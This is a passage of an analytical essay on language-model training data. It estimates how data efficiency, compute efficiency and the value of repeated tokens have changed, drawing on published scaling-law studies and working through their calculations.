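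V4-Flash's raw token count has to be estimated. If 10% to 40% of web text is usable, as Villalobos and colleagues judged, its 32 trillion training tokens required 80 to 320 trillion raw tokens, assuming the training tokens were all distinct and came from the web. That is 2.5 to 10 times GPT-3's raw text, for 107 times as many training tokens. Keeping only one part in 79 would have required about 2,500 trillion raw tokens, more than the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range for the whole indexed web.

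Training token counts leave out the text that filtering discards. Since GPT-3, developers have mostly not published counts of their raw text, so readers can't tell from their reports how much of the later improvement depended on discarding text.

### How large the fall could be

The smaller LLaMA models give a rough estimate of how far the minimum number of tokens needed for a given ability fell by 2023. LLaMA-13B, trained on 1.0 trillion tokens, scored 79.2% on HellaSwag, against 78.9% for GPT-3. It used 3.3 times as many tokens as GPT-3 and a quarter of the compute, but it also had 13 billion parameters, about one-thirteenth as many.

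The corrected Chinchilla constants can adjust for size. They predict a loss of 2.007 for GPT-3. For a model of 13 billion parameters, the irreducible loss and the penalty for small size already add up to 1.963, which leaves 0.044 for the data penalty:

2,085·D^(-0.366) = 0.044, so D ≈ 5.7 trillion tokens

If equal HellaSwag scores mean equal loss, LLaMA-13B used 1.0 trillion tokens to reach a loss for which the 2022 baseline would have needed 5.7 trillion. This multiplier of 5.7 is very sensitive to GPT-3's loss. It drops to about 2 if the true loss was 1% higher than the formula predicts, and rises to 29 if it was 1% lower. The lower end is more likely because the formula treats all of GPT-3's tokens as new. Counting only its 240 billion unique tokens gives a multiplier of about 3. Part of that gain must come from better text rather than better methods, since Touvron and colleagues kept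 only the web pages that most resembled Wikipedia's references.

The Epoch AI essay on software progress describes a statistical attempt by its author and colleagues to separate these effects, splitting progress in language models into gains from using text better and gains from using parameters better. They attributed most of the gain to text, but this result was also unstable. The uncertainty was very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. The author calls it "pretty weak evidence".

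The leading disclosed models use 110 to 150 times as many training tokens as GPT-3. The minimum number of tokens needed to match GPT-3's score probably fell by a factor of two or three by 2023, largely through better text, but it could have fallen by much more. Developers' reports from after 2023 give little evidence about this minimum, because all the models they describe used at least 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3 and scored far above it. A direct test would be to train models with a current recipe on smaller and smaller corpora until the MMLU score dropped to GPT-3's 43.9%. In 2020, OpenAI instead varied model size, training eight models on the same 300 billion tokens.

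## Has data efficiency improved as fast as compute efficiency?

Published estimates of the yearly gain in compute efficiency range from 1.6 to 60 times. Nobody has published a comparable series for data efficiency, so we have to infer from the compute estimates whether the number of tokens needed for a given ability has fallen as fast. The answer depends on what produced the compute gains.

### How fast compute efficiency has risen

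*Algorithmic progress in language models* is the most cited estimate. Its team collected about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on Wikipedia articles or Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They then added time to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A·(N·e^(g·t))^(-a) + B·(D·e^(h·t))^(-b)

Here t is years since a reference date, g is the yearly growth in what each parameter is worth, and h is the yearly growth in what each token is worth. Compute is proportional to N·D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h. The fit gave a halving time of 6.1 months for the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. The median across all variants of the formula was 7.5 months, and the headline figure is about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22. Halving every 8 months means compute efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64.

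The interval is wide because newer models were both larger and better designed, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The formula also assumes that every laboratory has the same software quality at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argues that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

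Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score fitted to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To separate software from compute, they estimated how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, averaging the slopes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Frontier models had improved much faster than their extra compute would explain, by an amount equivalent to a sixfold fall in required compute each year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. The first two Llama families give fourfold and fivefold falls a year, the third gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

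Other estimates compare the training compute of models with similar scores, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, scored about the same, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives one of the highest estimates that anyone defends, and a commenter on it says the estimate is too high.

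Epoch AI's 2026 review collects these studies, whose central estimates for pretraining range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The author's best guess, which also counts training after pretraining, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Much of this literature comes from Epoch AI, including both studies described above, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

The review's most concrete example compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. The review derives a two- to fivefold yearly gain in compute efficiency from the relation between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's non-reasoning models.

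gpt-oss-20b is also a good example of compute efficiency rising without any saving in tokens. Epoch AI's table lists an estimated 23 trillion training tokens for it, 77 times as many as for GPT-3. With the same training compute as GPT-3, a model trained on that many tokens can have only about 2.3 billion active parameters. OpenAI got a much better model from the same number of operations by training a much smaller network on far more text.

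### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained transformers, the type of network behind all the models discussed so far, and LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time. The models were very small, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They then swapped individual components of the transformer for older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

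Most components mattered little. Newer activation functions, position encodings, normalization methods and optimizers each saved less than a factor of two. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different because the saving grew with the size of the run. At one loss threshold the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a stricter one it needed 29 times as much. Extended to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gap reaches 352 times. Chinchilla's correction to the balance of parameters and tokens adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6:

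352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The published total is a 3,360-fold improvement, or about 2.1 times a year, and the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of it in logarithmic terms. The gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which the team thinks could come from better data, better tokenizers, smaller inventions or errors in its own extrapolation. Extrapolation error is a serious possibility because, according to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, which puts the 2023 figure five orders of magnitude beyond them.

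If the result holds, the yearly rates would show software progress even for a developer who adopted the transformer in 2018 and changed nothing else, because larger training runs widen the transformer's lead over the LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, that developer would have made no progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay that relies heavily on these experiments, estimates that all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla's correction, probably total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Its author admits having no experience training language models.

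The two large gains help least with the shortage of text, because the transformer has already been adopted and Chinchilla's correction saved compute by using more tokens.

### Better text or better recipes?

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of the progress came from data. His main example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but is vastly better. He attributed the difference to a larger training set that is much closer to the skills benchmarks test, with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. He described his evidence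 as "theoretically just vibes" and proposed testing the claim by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

Gundlach and colleagues reply to Millidge by citing a large comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most older web corpora in it were within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency, although its creators claimed a factor of ten for their own new dataset. Epoch AI finds Millidge's case plausible but notes that some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic text.

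Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Training on good mathematics problems strongly affects benchmark scores but has little effect on loss on a fixed sample of Wikipedia. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a guess of about 4.5 times a year for overall progress and somewhat below three for progress measured by loss alone, and attributes the gap partly to developers turning to better data and reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues could therefore be right about loss while Millidge is right about benchmarks.

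In September 2026 Patel and Han ran a small version of the test Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they picked one openly published recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is much larger, and its text was selected by a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite the test in a revision of their paper as a sign that newer datasets could matter more.

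Patel and Han trained combinations of the two at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied the model size to find the split between parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Training GPT-3 took about 32,000 times as much compute. Every run used the same tokenizer and context length, and they tuned the learning rate for the different recipes.

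Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so they scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that are mostly multiple-choice questions. For each newer recipe or corpus, they found the smallest compute budget at which a model matched the score of the 2019 version. The ratio of the two budgets is the compute saving.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better corpora saved a factor of 12.0 and six years of better recipes a factor of 3.7. The yearly rates are 1.51 for data (error range 1.45 to 1.57) and 1.24 for recipes (1.19 to 1.29). Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty on recipes to be larger, because the results depend heavily on settings they could not search exhaustively.

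They also trained all 49 combinations once each at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A simple model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a newer recipe helped about as much on old text as on new. But multiplying the separate compute savings overstates the total. Going from the 2019 recipe and corpus to those of 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 overall, whereas multiplying the separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined their components, getting a gain of 7.9 times instead of the 21.7 predicted from the separate gains.

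The Pile, a 2020 mixture of 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with English multiple-choice questions. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's older one at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on a common corpus. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark, and they had to extrapolate to estimate the savings for both.

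The experiment's caveats mostly concern scale. Several inventions in the newer recipes exist to keep very large runs stable or to handle long contexts, so their value can't be measured in runs this small. Better filtering may also help large models less, because they have spare capacity for mediocre text. The experiment leaves out synthetic text, text written by paid experts, and everything after pretraining. Most of the corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl, so progress from better selection draws on a finite stock of text.

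The experiment supports Millidge's claim about data but doesn't test his explanation, because he credited synthetic and expert-written material made to match the tasks, while Patel and Han got their gain by choosing better web pages. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reached a similar figure by a much rougher method. Nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73, matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The essay splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. The factor of 8 is a guess chosen to make the product equal 600, so it adds almost nothing to the evidence.

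### From compute savings to token savings

A compute saving becomes a token saving through the formula D = √(k·C/6), where k is the number of training tokens per parameter. If the old method needs s times as much compute as the new one, the ratio of their token counts is

D_old/D_new = √(s · k_old/k_new)

When k stays the same, this is the square root of s. The 12-fold saving from better corpora becomes √12 ≈ 3.5 times fewer tokens, with a model 3.5 times smaller. The table applies the same rule to the yearly rates. Its last column is calculated, and none of these teams measured it.

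| Estimate | Measured by | Compute saving per year | Implied token saving per year, k fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Judgement | 10 | 3.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Patel and Han, corpora and recipes together | 10 benchmarks | 1.57 | 1.25 |
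| Patel and Han, corpora only | 10 benchmarks | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 10 benchmarks | 1.24 | 1.11 |

The assumption that k is fixed can be badly wrong. Chinchilla's correction raised k from about 1 to 20. For the compute-optimal run that matches Gopher's loss, the formula gives √(2 × 1.07/20) ≈ 0.33, which means the run needs about three times as many tokens as Gopher.

It can also fail in the other direction. Suppose better text makes each token worth 12 old ones, while each parameter is worth the same as before. The developer then trains a model of the same size on a twelfth of the tokens, so the whole compute saving comes from using fewer tokens, and the best k falls from 20 to under 2. If instead an invention makes each parameter worth 12 old ones, the model shrinks and the token count doesn't change. The square root is the middle case, in which tokens and parameters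 gain equally. For Patel and Han's corpora, the token saving could be anywhere from a factor of 1 (no saving) to a factor of 12.

Knowing the best k for each corpus would settle this, and Patel and Han's search for the best split at every budget is the right kind of experiment to find it. However, they chose the split by loss, and the split with the lowest loss may not have the highest benchmark score. Evidence that cleaner text lowers the best ratio suggests that the true saving from better corpora is above 3.5. If the ratio fell from 20 to 10, for example, the saving would be √24 ≈ 4.9.

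The smaller LLaMA models give a rough outside check. Based on them, the fewest tokens needed to match GPT-3 had probably fallen by a factor of two or three by early 2023, about 2.75 years after GPT-3. For that period, the fixed-ratio rule gives a factor of 1.9 at Patel and Han's combined rate, 4.2 at an eight-month halving time and 24 at Epoch AI's best guess. If all the gain at an eight-month halving time had gone to tokens, the factor would be 17. The slower rates fit better, but the LLaMA estimate could be several times too high or too low.

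These savings apply only to the text left after filtering. A stricter filter that lets a model train on 3.5 times fewer tokens still uses up more of the web if it keeps less than 29% of the text the old filter kept.

Better corpora don't count as data efficiency, so only the recipe side of the experiment measures it. With k fixed, the recipes' 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency over six years is equivalent to about a 1.9-fold gain in token efficiency, or 11% a year. The annual rate would be zero if the gain went entirely to parameters and 24% if it went entirely to tokens. On this evidence, learning per token has improved much more slowly than compute efficiency. However, researchers designed the recipes to save compute when fresh text was plentiful, so this rate is weak evidence of how fast data efficiency could improve if they aimed for it.

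### Why there is no direct series

The growth rate h in the 2024 formula is the closest thing to a published series for learning per token. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses it to break down the improvement in predictions from a 2012 network to GPT-3. The first version attributes 16.8% of the improvement to better use of data and 2.1% to better use of parameters. The published version attributes 24.4% to data and has no separate share for parameters. Taken literally, these shares would mean nearly all progress in software was progress in data efficiency. But the split is unstable, and the fit can't distinguish better text from better learning, as the paper states.

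Developers' own reports can't fill the gap, because few developers have had any reason to find out how little text would have been enough.

Measuring data efficiency directly over time would require testing every year's training recipe on the same corpus and the same held-out sample. Researchers would train each recipe on several amounts of unique text, tune the model size and learning rate separately for each, and record the lowest loss. The multiplier for a year would be how many times as much text the 2019 recipe needs to match that loss. They would have to repeat this at several corpus sizes, because a gain at one billion tokens may vanish at a hundred billion. They would also have to set a compute limit for each recipe, since more compute can partly make up for missing text.

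This experiment is feasible. One pass over 100 billion tokens with a 5-billion-parameter model takes 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Testing seven recipes at five model sizes, with three repeats each, would take 105 runs and about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as training GPT-3 took. The corpus would be only a thousandth of the estimated stock of unique text. Ten passes per recipe would take ten times as much compute, and the older recipes would need new settings to avoid overfitting, which means memorising the training text at the expense of predicting other text.

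## How much is a repeated token worth?

When fresh text runs out, a developer can train on the same text again. Computer-vision researchers routinely train for hundreds of epochs, but until 2023 most developers of large language models stopped after about one. How much training the estimated 100 trillion unique tokens of public text can support depends on how much a model learns from each additional epoch.

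### Four epochs, then decay

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters on parts of C4, a filtered web corpus, for up to 1,500 epochs. In the largest comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. Models with 4.2 billion parameters showed no significant difference on 19 language tasks up to about four epochs. The benefit of further repetition then shrank, and it almost vanished beyond about 16 epochs.

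To put this into a scaling law, the team assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what a token still has to teach each time it trains on it, so every repeat is worth a little less than the one before. Summing the shrinking series gives the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have taught the model as much:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

To account for repeated text, D′ replaces D, the number of training tokens, in the Chinchilla law. D′ is the number of unique tokens that would be equally useful. It depends on the number of unique tokens U, the number of epochs, and a constant R* that sets how fast repeats lose value. The fitted R* was 15.4, so training for four epochs is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. D′ can never exceed U(1 + R*), or 16.4 times the unique text, no matter how many epochs there are.

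That ceiling is uncertain because it depends on which version of the law is used. The R* of 15.4 comes from a version that also discounts parameters beyond what the text can support. When the team discounted only the repeated tokens, R* was 2.9, the ceiling was 3.9 times the unique text, and the fit was only slightly worse. Villalobos and colleagues took a range of 3 to 15 times from this work for their estimate of the text stock, but cut the top to 5 because a gain of 15 times would take an impractical number of epochs.

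The formula also cannot represent harm from repetition, because D′ can level off but never fall. Some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, had losses that rose partway through training, and the team left the clearest cases out of the fit.

### Early evidence of harm

A year earlier, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had found in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* that repeating a small part of the training data could make a model much worse. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% appeared once and 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. When that sample was 0.1% of the total and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as one half its size.

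Repetition did the most damage at intermediate repeat counts. The team suspects that a model can memorise a tiny sample using little of its capacity and can't memorise a large one at all, while memorising one in between takes up much of its capacity. The ability to copy a passage from earlier in the prompt suffered most. With 3% of the tokens repeated at the worst count, some models copied as badly as models a third their size, although their general loss was no worse than that of models about 15% smaller.

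*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with compute-optimal budgets and models of 34 to 344 million parameters. The worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest. At that count, the smallest model did as well as a clean run with 81% of the compute, and the largest as well as one with 67%. For a model of about 62 billion parameters, the fitted curve puts the worst count at a single use, which makes no sense because text used once is not repeated. The team treats the curve as a trend, not an exact prediction for very large models.

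Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, also found that repeating whole corpora hurt performance. They trained T5 models, which learn to fill in missing words, on about 34 billion tokens each. Some models had only 537 million unique tokens, repeated for 64 epochs, or 134 million, repeated for 256. Models with less unique text did worse, and larger models were hurt more. A model with over two billion parameters and 134 million unique tokens did worse than a model with 784 million parameters and four times as much unique text.

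### Measuring the value of a repeat

In September 2026, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, traced much of this disagreement to the comparisons that each group had chosen. Researchers can compare a repeated run with one epoch on the same text, which shows whether the extra epochs were worth running. Or they can compare it with an equally long run on fresh text, which shows how much the lack of text cost. Chai and Xiong did both for the same models and defined the value of a repeated token as

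η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

D is the number of training tokens and U is the number of unique ones, so D − U is the number of repeated tokens. U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would bring the same model to the same loss in one epoch. If η is 1, a repeated token is as useful as a fresh one. If η is 0, the repeats did not help, and if it is negative, they made the model worse.

In one run, a model with 59 million parameters trained twice on 25 billion tokens and reached the loss that 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have given. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, which makes η = 21.2/25, or 0.85. The loss barely changes with more text at this point, so a 0.2% error in measuring it could put η between 0.63 and 1.12.

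Their main experiment trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters in 175 runs on Common Crawl text, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and 1 to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every budget. Over eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 fresh tokens at 300 tokens per parameter, and zero or less at 5.

Chai and Xiong call the number of epochs at which η falls to one half the critical epoch count:

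R_c ≈ 2.7·(D/N)^0.24

The measured number of epochs was four to five at up to 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, and it hardly changed with model size. If a repeated token is worth half as much as a new one, five epochs are equivalent to one epoch on 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as much text, and ten epochs to one on 5.5 times as much. Both figures are far below Muennighoff and colleagues' limit of 16.4.

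For the cost of repetition, they compared each run with an equally long one on fresh text. The excess loss followed a single quantity:

excess loss ≈ 0.0203·z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)·N/U

z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong measure loss in bits per byte of text. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.028 in the per-token loss used so far. The formula accounted for 96% of the variation in the 113 repeated runs whose excess loss was large enough to measure.

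### Why the early results seemed to conflict

Calculating z for the earlier experiments shows how different they were.

| Experiment | Parameters | Repeated text | Epochs | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 44 billion tokens | 4 | 0.6 | Loss 0.5% above fresh text |
| Xue and colleagues, smaller model | 784 million | 537 million tokens | 64 | 92 | Worse than fresh text |
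| Hernandez and colleagues | 800 million | 100 million tokens, a tenth of the training mix | 100 | 790 | Like a model half the size |
| Xue and colleagues, larger model | over 2 billion | 134 million tokens | 256 | about 5,000 | Worse than the smaller model |

The results are consistent because the first experiment involved mild repetition and the others extreme repetition. Only the direction of Chai and Xiong's result carries over to the extreme cases, because their runs had far smaller values of z. The damage from repetition also follows a different curve when only part of the training mix repeats. In their tests with 45-million-parameter models, scaling the main formula by the repeated share overstated this damage about fourfold.

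The number of unique tokens per parameter also explains why some groups found that larger models tolerate less repetition and others didn't. With unique text fixed at one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15.3 for a model of 127 million parameters to 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and then 3.6 for a model of 2 billion. When the unique text grew with the model, at 2.5 tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Developers who have used most of the web and keep building larger models are in the first situation. If they double the number of parameters without new text, the best number of epochs falls by about 30%, according to the fitted trend.

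The value of a repeated token also depends on when it is repeated and on the type of text. When Chai and Xiong trained models on each portion of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, which is a very large increase. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on computer code was clearly performing worse than it had earlier in training, while one trained on books was not. Code is more repetitive than prose, so a model probably learns what it can from code sooner.

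### When more epochs raise the loss

The idea behind z came from Lovelace and colleagues, who had trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. They kept the Chinchilla law, counted every repeat as if it were fresh, and added a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A·N^(-a) + B·D^(-b) + P·(R − 1)·N/U

P is a fitted constant. Repeats still shrink the data term, but each one also adds to the penalty, so the loss eventually rises. In a version with more constants, each extra epoch adds a larger penalty than the last. Even the simple version above fitted the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own formula did. Chai and Xiong's data also support adding a penalty. Of their 80 repeated runs that could be compared with a single-epoch run on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss than the single-epoch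 run. An effective-data formula can't reproduce this because it never gives a repeat a negative value.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested the model size and number of epochs that each law predicts to be best. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, these were 700 million parameters and 10 epochs under the Chinchilla law, 950 million and 7 epochs under the effective-data law, and 2.2 billion and 3 epochs under their own law. They trained all three models, and the one chosen using their law had the lowest loss, about 0.09 below the second best. It also did best on a set of 19 benchmark tasks.

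This contradicts the earlier advice from Muennighoff and colleagues to put extra compute into epochs slightly faster than into parameters. In a larger-scale test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, they found that a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla law recommends had a lower loss than the recommended model. But they didn't test an even larger model trained for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a choice in the earlier analysis.

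Chai and Xiong take a position in between, advising that model size and epochs both be increased until the number of epochs nears the critical count. With one billion unique tokens, their fitted loss was lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, and more compute raised it. However, their main experiment never went below 5 training tokens per parameter, and the winning 2.2-billion-parameter model had 0.7. Very large models trained briefly may therefore still improve beyond the stopping point given by Chai and Xiong's formula, but they cost more to run.

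All these limits depend on the training recipe. Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, nor dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. In Lovelace and colleagues' runs, strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, and ensembles can move the limits further. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which learn to recover masked words, also gain more from repeated text.

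### When only one source is scarce

Developers rarely repeat a whole corpus evenly. OpenAI, for example, repeated only some of GPT-3's sources. Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple studied uneven repetition in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), using over 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited amount of text from a scarce source, such as 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German, with as much fresh English as the run needed, and measured the loss on the scarce source.

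The best number of repeats of the scarce text reached 15 to 20, several times the usual limit of about four for a whole corpus. Fresh English keeps the model learning general patterns and makes it harder to memorise the German. The team's law reflects this by giving the two kinds of text separate terms:

D_eff = (1 − h)·D + τ·U_s·(1 + r₁·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

Here h is the share of training tokens from the scarce source, U_s is the number of unique tokens in that source, r is the number of times the model trains on it, and τ is the value of its tokens relative to general ones. The constant r₁ plays the same role as R*. The value gained from repeating the scarce text levels off, while the first term grows with every fresh token.

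The best share of German in the training data depends on the length of the run. With 50 million German tokens, it was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to repeating the German text about 20 times. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss on German when the team chose the share well.

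Chai and Xiong filled part of a fixed training budget with repeated text in nine different mixtures, on web text, code and books, and the models did worse than with fresh text every time. But fresh text may not exist for a language with little writing or for a small field of science.

Developers who run short of text can also train on code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the English text with Python code in models with 4.2 billion parameters, without lowering the average score on language tasks. They suggested doubling the corpus with code and training for four epochs, which they expected to work as well as having eight times as much unique text. That estimate is a little optimistic given their loss results for four epochs, and it assumes that code is plentiful.

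### Ten trillion tokens, four times

Suppose that a developer has 10 trillion unique tokens and trains on them for four epochs. The run has 40 trillion training tokens, of which 30 trillion are repeats. If η is 0.8, the text acts like

10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 trillion fresh tokens

and not like 40 trillion. The data-efficiency multiplier over a single epoch is 3.4. With demand for text growing 2.4 times a year, that delays the shortage by 1.4 years, but the median exhaustion date of 2028 already includes this delay, because Villalobos and colleagues allowed for a gain of up to five times from repetition.

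The choice of 0.8 is at the favourable end of the direct measurements. Chai and Xiong trained models for four epochs on one billion unique tokens and found that η was 0.81 with 59 million parameters (17 unique tokens per parameter), 0.72 with 252 million (about four) and 0.59 with 1 billion (one). A model with two trillion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens would have five per parameter, close to the middle case, so its training data would be worth about 32 trillion tokens. At one unique token per parameter, the result would be about 28 trillion. The largest comparison is the 8.7-billion-parameter run of Muennighoff and colleagues, where using their fitted curve to convert the 0.5% loss gap into tokens gives an η of about 0.77.

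That run is also the closest to the example, which has about 230 times as much unique text and 230 times as many parameters. Chai and Xiong's largest model had only 2 billion parameters, a thousandth as many as the example. Whether η stays the same at the example's scale depends on how quickly the harm from repetition shrinks as scale increases.

Fresh text lowers the loss less as the training set grows. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, going from 10 to 40 trillion fresh tokens lowers it by about 0.0145. For η to be 0.8, training for four epochs on 10 trillion tokens can add at most 0.0013 to the loss compared with training on 40 trillion fresh ones. Repetition added about 0.011 in the 8.7-billion-parameter run, so the increase would have to shrink about eightfold. If it stayed the same, the four epochs would be worth about 13 trillion fresh tokens.

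The excess loss from repeating text shrinks as models grow under the effective-data formula, but not under Chai and Xiong's. At five unique tokens per parameter, their formula gives an excess loss of about 0.03 at any model size. That is more than the whole benefit of the fresh text, so four epochs would be worse than one. But the formula predicts three times the excess that Muennighoff and colleagues measured at 8.7 billion parameters, so it is probably too pessimistic for large models. In a separate set of Chai and Xiong's runs, the harm did fall with model size.

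Their most careful test of the effect of model size gave mixed results. They drew half of each training budget from text repeated eight times, at 20 training tokens per parameter. From 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the excess loss fell by 33% on web text and 21% on code, while the benefit of fresh text, estimated from their fitted curve, fell by about 46%. If this trend continued, η would slowly decline as models grew. For a plain training recipe, 34 trillion is therefore nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, though strong weight decay could make up some of the difference.

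Mixture-of-experts models add another uncertainty, because their total and active parameter counts differ so much. Xue and colleagues found that such a model overfitted in almost the same way as an ordinary model with a similar number of total parameters, despite using about a third of the operations. If this holds for frontier models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would overfit like an ordinary model with 1.6 trillion parameters, even though only 49 billion are active for each token.

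The largest model known to have trained this way is Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters that trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues report that its loss on held-out text fell throughout training. Chai and Xiong's trend for fixed text predicts that such a model does best with about 4.2 epochs, so Galactica's result is roughly consistent with the trend, even though Galactica is 60 times the size of their largest model. Nobody trained the same model on fresh text for comparison, so its η is unknown.

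## Can extra compute replace missing text?

With a plain training recipe, repeating the same text stops helping after a handful of epochs, however much compute is left. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to use that compute. They study an artificial setting in which the corpus is fixed, compute is unlimited, and the only goal is the lowest loss on held-out text. Real developers will always have limited compute, but it is growing so much faster than the web's text that they are moving towards this setting.

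### Why the standard recipe overfits

In the fullest study of this setting, Kim and colleagues at Stanford University trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of filtered web text, about the length of 1,400 books. The largest model had seven parameters per token, 140 times Chinchilla's ratio of one parameter for every 20 tokens.

Kim and colleagues first tuned a standard recipe and found that the best number of epochs was eight for the two smaller models and four for the two larger ones. With more epochs, the loss on the training text kept falling while the loss on held-out text rose. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million. A model with several parameters per token can memorise the exact wording of its training text, and each extra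 epoch makes this more likely. The best loss from any standard run was 3.75.

A default setting that the team noticed late also made the largest model unusually wide and shallow, which may have slightly worsened its results.

### Heavier weight decay

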